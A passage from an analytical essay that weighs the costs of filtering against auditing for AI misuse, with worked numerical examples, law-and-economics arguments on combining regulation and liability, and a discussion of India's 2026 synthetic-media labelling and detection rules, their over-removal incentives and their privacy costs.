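Averages can also be misleading. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 harmful requests each do damage of 10 and the last one does damage of 400,000. The average is about 410, so audits are the better choice in the example, even though one request accounts for nearly all the harm. A provider should therefore do the calculation separately for each subject, and probably block the subject that includes the rare disaster.

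The example also assumes that a blocked user loses the full 10. Many would rephrase the question or use another model, so wrongful blocks would do less damage. But intruders can do the same, so the filter would also be less useful. The example also treats all harm as money that could in principle compensate the victim, which is reasonable for a stolen database but hardly for a death.

### Why use both

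A provider can filter requests and also audit the users whose requests get through. If the filter stops 90% of the harmful requests that audits fail to deter, only 4% of the original harmful requests succeed, and the cost per request is 0.25 + 0.00004H. Adding audits to the filter is worthwhile when the harm, H, exceeds about 830. The extra benefit may be smaller in practice, since people who know how to get past a filter are probably also harder to deter.

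Economists have two main arguments for using regulation and liability together. One is Shavell's, which Kolstad and colleagues summarise. A regulator that doesn't know how much damage each firm could do has to require the same level of care from all of them, which is too much for the safer firms and too little for the more dangerous ones. Liability alone is also too weak, for the reasons already given. When the two are combined, firms that could do little damage meet the minimum standard, and the threat of liability leads the more dangerous firms to exceed it.

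Kolstad and colleagues make a different argument, which applies even if every firm can pay and every victim sues. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for an accident only if a court decides that it took too little care, and the firm has to guess how much care the court will require. This uncertainty can lead it to take too little care or too much. Suppose that a precaution would reduce expected accident costs from 40 to 25. A firm might skip the precaution even if it costs less than the 15 it saves, because it expects the court not to require it, or take it even if it costs more than 15, because it fears the court will.

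- If the precaution costs 10, the firm should take it. But if the firm expects a 50% chance of being held liable with or without the precaution, it saves only 7.5 and does without.
- If the precaution costs 18, it is not worth taking. But if it lowers the chance of liability from 60% to 20%, the firm's expected payments fall from 24 to 5, a saving of 19, and the firm takes it anyway.

A minimum standard can correct the first mistake. In the published version of their article, Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) argue that prior regulation can correct the inefficiencies of relying on negligence liability alone. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) found that the article's proof needed one more assumption, which they consider mild. A frontier developer that has promised "appropriate testing" under California's law is in a similar position to the firm in the example, since it can't know what a court will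 later call appropriate.

The minimum standard should be lower when firms can also be sued. The prospect of a lawsuit gives them some reason to exceed the standard, so a regulator that sets it as if it were the only protection would make them spend too much on precautions.

Filters and audits can work in a similar way, although the economists' proof concerns precautions, not lies. Suppose the provider could also use a looser filter, which stops 80% of harmful requests and blocks only 0.5% of legitimate ones. Without audits, the strict filter becomes the better choice once the harm exceeds about 1,500. If audits already deter 60% of harmful requests, fewer reach the filter, so the looser one remains better until the harm exceeds about 3,750. A provider that introduces audits without loosening its filter could therefore be refusing honest users for too little gain in safety.

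### India's declaration that became a gate

India's 2026 rules on synthetic media combine the methods in a way that loses much of the benefit of a declaration. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued them on 10 February, and they took effect ten days later. They cover computer-generated or computer-altered audio and visual content that people are likely to mistake for a real person or event. According to Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026), the rules do not cover AI-written text or routine edits such as colour adjustment.

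Stricter duties apply to social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India. According to King Stubb & Kasiva's *Who Must Label AI-Generated Content In India* (2026), before publishing an upload, these platforms must ask the user to declare whether it is synthetic, verify the answer with automated tools or other technical measures, and add a prominent label if either the answer or the check indicates that it is.

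A platform can accept a user's "yes", since few people would falsely describe their own video as AI-generated. But it must check every "no" before anyone sees the video, so it needs a detector that works on undeclared content. Once it has one, the declaration adds little. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Legislative Update* (2026) describes the duties on platforms as "gatekeeping obligations". Lawful synthetic content can still appear, usually with a label. The rules separately require platforms and AI tools to prevent users from making or sharing unlawful synthetic content, including child sexual abuse material, false documents and deceptive deepfakes.

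The platform faces the heaviest penalty when it misses a false "no". If it knowingly permitted or promoted synthetic content that breaks the rules, or failed to act on it, the law treats it as having failed in its duty of care, and it may lose its safe harbour, the legal protection from liability for what its users post. Users who share unlawful synthetic content face removal of the content, suspension and possibly prosecution. A user who gives a false answer about an otherwise lawful video seems to risk mainly the penalties in the platform's own terms, such as a suspended account. The user, who knows whether the video is synthetic, therefore risks much less than the platform, which has to guess.

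Before the rules were final, WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation that works on video evidence, asked the ministry to withdraw the verification duty because "AI detection is not an exact science". The ministry made other changes, including dropping a requirement for labels to cover 10% of an image, but kept verification. *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026) reports that WITNESS's own benchmark found detectors inconsistent across file types and contexts, with many false positives and false negatives. It warns that platforms could flag genuine footage of abuses while missing good deepfakes.

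*India Bets on AI Detection. Every Regulator Should Watch What Happens Next* (2026), by Alimardani, Castellanos and Santos of WITNESS, describes a photograph of a protester in Tehran that somebody had sharpened with AI. The Iranian government pointed to traces of the editing and called the picture fabricated, although fact-checkers had verified the event. A detector that only reports whether AI was involved would not have settled the dispute. Alimardani, Castellanos and Santos want files to carry a record of what each tool changed, which would be a more informative declaration than "yes" or "no". They acknowledge that such records can be stripped or faked.

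They also argue that the penalties encourage platforms to remove too much. A platform that leaves up a forbidden video may lose its legal protection, but the rules impose no penalty for removing a lawful one. Suppose that leaving up a forbidden video costs the platform 1,000 on average, while removing a lawful one costs the platform 1 in lost traffic and the uploader 50. The platform minimizes its expected losses by removing any video with more than a 0.1% chance of being forbidden. If it also had to compensate the uploader, that threshold would rise to about 5%.

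According to Meta figures cited in *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026), the company restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months. The increase follows from a separate change made on the same day as the declaration rule, which requires large platforms to find and block exact copies of material they have already removed on government orders, so it is not evidence about the declaration rule itself. But platforms risk losing safe harbour under both duties, and the increase shows how sharply a platform may expand automated removal in response to that threat.

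An official of the Congress party's youth wing has challenged the copy-blocking rule in the Delhi High Court. The blocked posts included birthday wishes and a wedding invitation to Rahul Gandhi, the Congress politician who leads the opposition in the lower house of parliament, according to Hindustan Times' *Youth Congress should approach grievance officer over Rahul Gandhi-related posts*. Meta replied that the official should have complained to its grievance officer first. Platforms must resolve such complaints within seven days, which weakens WITNESS's claim that users have no way to challenge a decision. But it is hard for users to write a complaint without knowing why a post was blocked, and according to the petition, Meta gave no reason.

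There is still a good argument for checking some content before publication. A fake video of a candidate that spreads two days before an election can do damage before any audit, and its uploader may be anonymous. Most synthetic videos are much less urgent, and a platform can add a missing label the next day. For these, it could accept the user's declaration, check a random sample and suspend accounts that repeatedly lie. WITNESS would limit checks before publication to material such as known child sexual abuse images, where detection is reliable and every viewing does further harm. Deceptive election videos are a harder case, because they are urgent but detectors may not recognise them.

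### What deterrence costs honest people

Audits need a log that connects each request to a person, whereas a filter can check a request without storing it. Such a log can reveal an illness, a business plan or a journalist's source, and people other than the auditor will want to see it. India's rules allow a platform to give a violator's identity to a victim who complains. WITNESS fears that people will use this rule to unmask journalists and activists, and wants a court to approve each disclosure. Alimardani and colleagues point to China, where real-name registration and compulsory logs allow the authorities to trace content to its author.

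Even a small loss of privacy affects the earlier comparison because every user bears it. If users value not being logged at 0.10 per request, which is 1% of the value of a legitimate answer, the loss from audits rises from 0.05 to 0.15 per request and the break-even harm falls from 500 to about 167. Many providers log requests even when they rely on filters, so the comparison should include only the loss from additional logging. Deleting records sooner would reduce this loss, but an auditor can't check a declaration once its record is deleted.

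Wrongful punishment can cause as large a loss. Suppose that audits examine 1% of requests and wrongly condemn 1% of the honest users they examine, and that each wrongly condemned user loses an account worth 1,000. That adds another 0.10 per honest request. With both losses included, audits lose at least 0.25 per request, and the filter does better at every level of harm. Audits also concentrate the loss on fewer people. The filter takes 10 from each of 200 honest users in 10,000, while the audits take 1,000 from one. Some people would consider that worse even if the totals were equal, particularly if the person punished had no chance to reply.

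Some users are better able than others to contest a false finding. If contesting one costs $300 in time and legal advice, a security firm whose account is worth $50,000 will do it, probably with a signed contract from the client. A freelancer whose account is worth $200 will give up even if she is certain to win. An auditor that estimates its error rate from successful appeals will therefore miss most of its mistakes about people like her. Blocking can also be unfair, as independent researchers who are ineligible for the higher access tiers have found, but it doesn't leave users with an accusation to answer.

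Curl and Rozenshtein warn that a system that relies heavily on remedies after the event may systematically undercompensate victims who cannot afford a lawyer, even if it works well for wealthy claimants with obvious injuries. An enforcer could use part of the penalty money to compensate victims without requiring them to sue. It could also pay the costs of anyone who successfully contests a finding, which would give it a reason to investigate carefully before accusing anyone.

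Starting with a warning would do less harm to honest people, since someone warned by mistake loses a few minutes instead of an account. The hospital trial suggests that a warning sent promptly can be enough for people the enforcer knows and can identify again. However, everyone could lie once without a penalty. This may be acceptable when a nurse opens a neighbour's record, but an intruder may need only one answer from the model.
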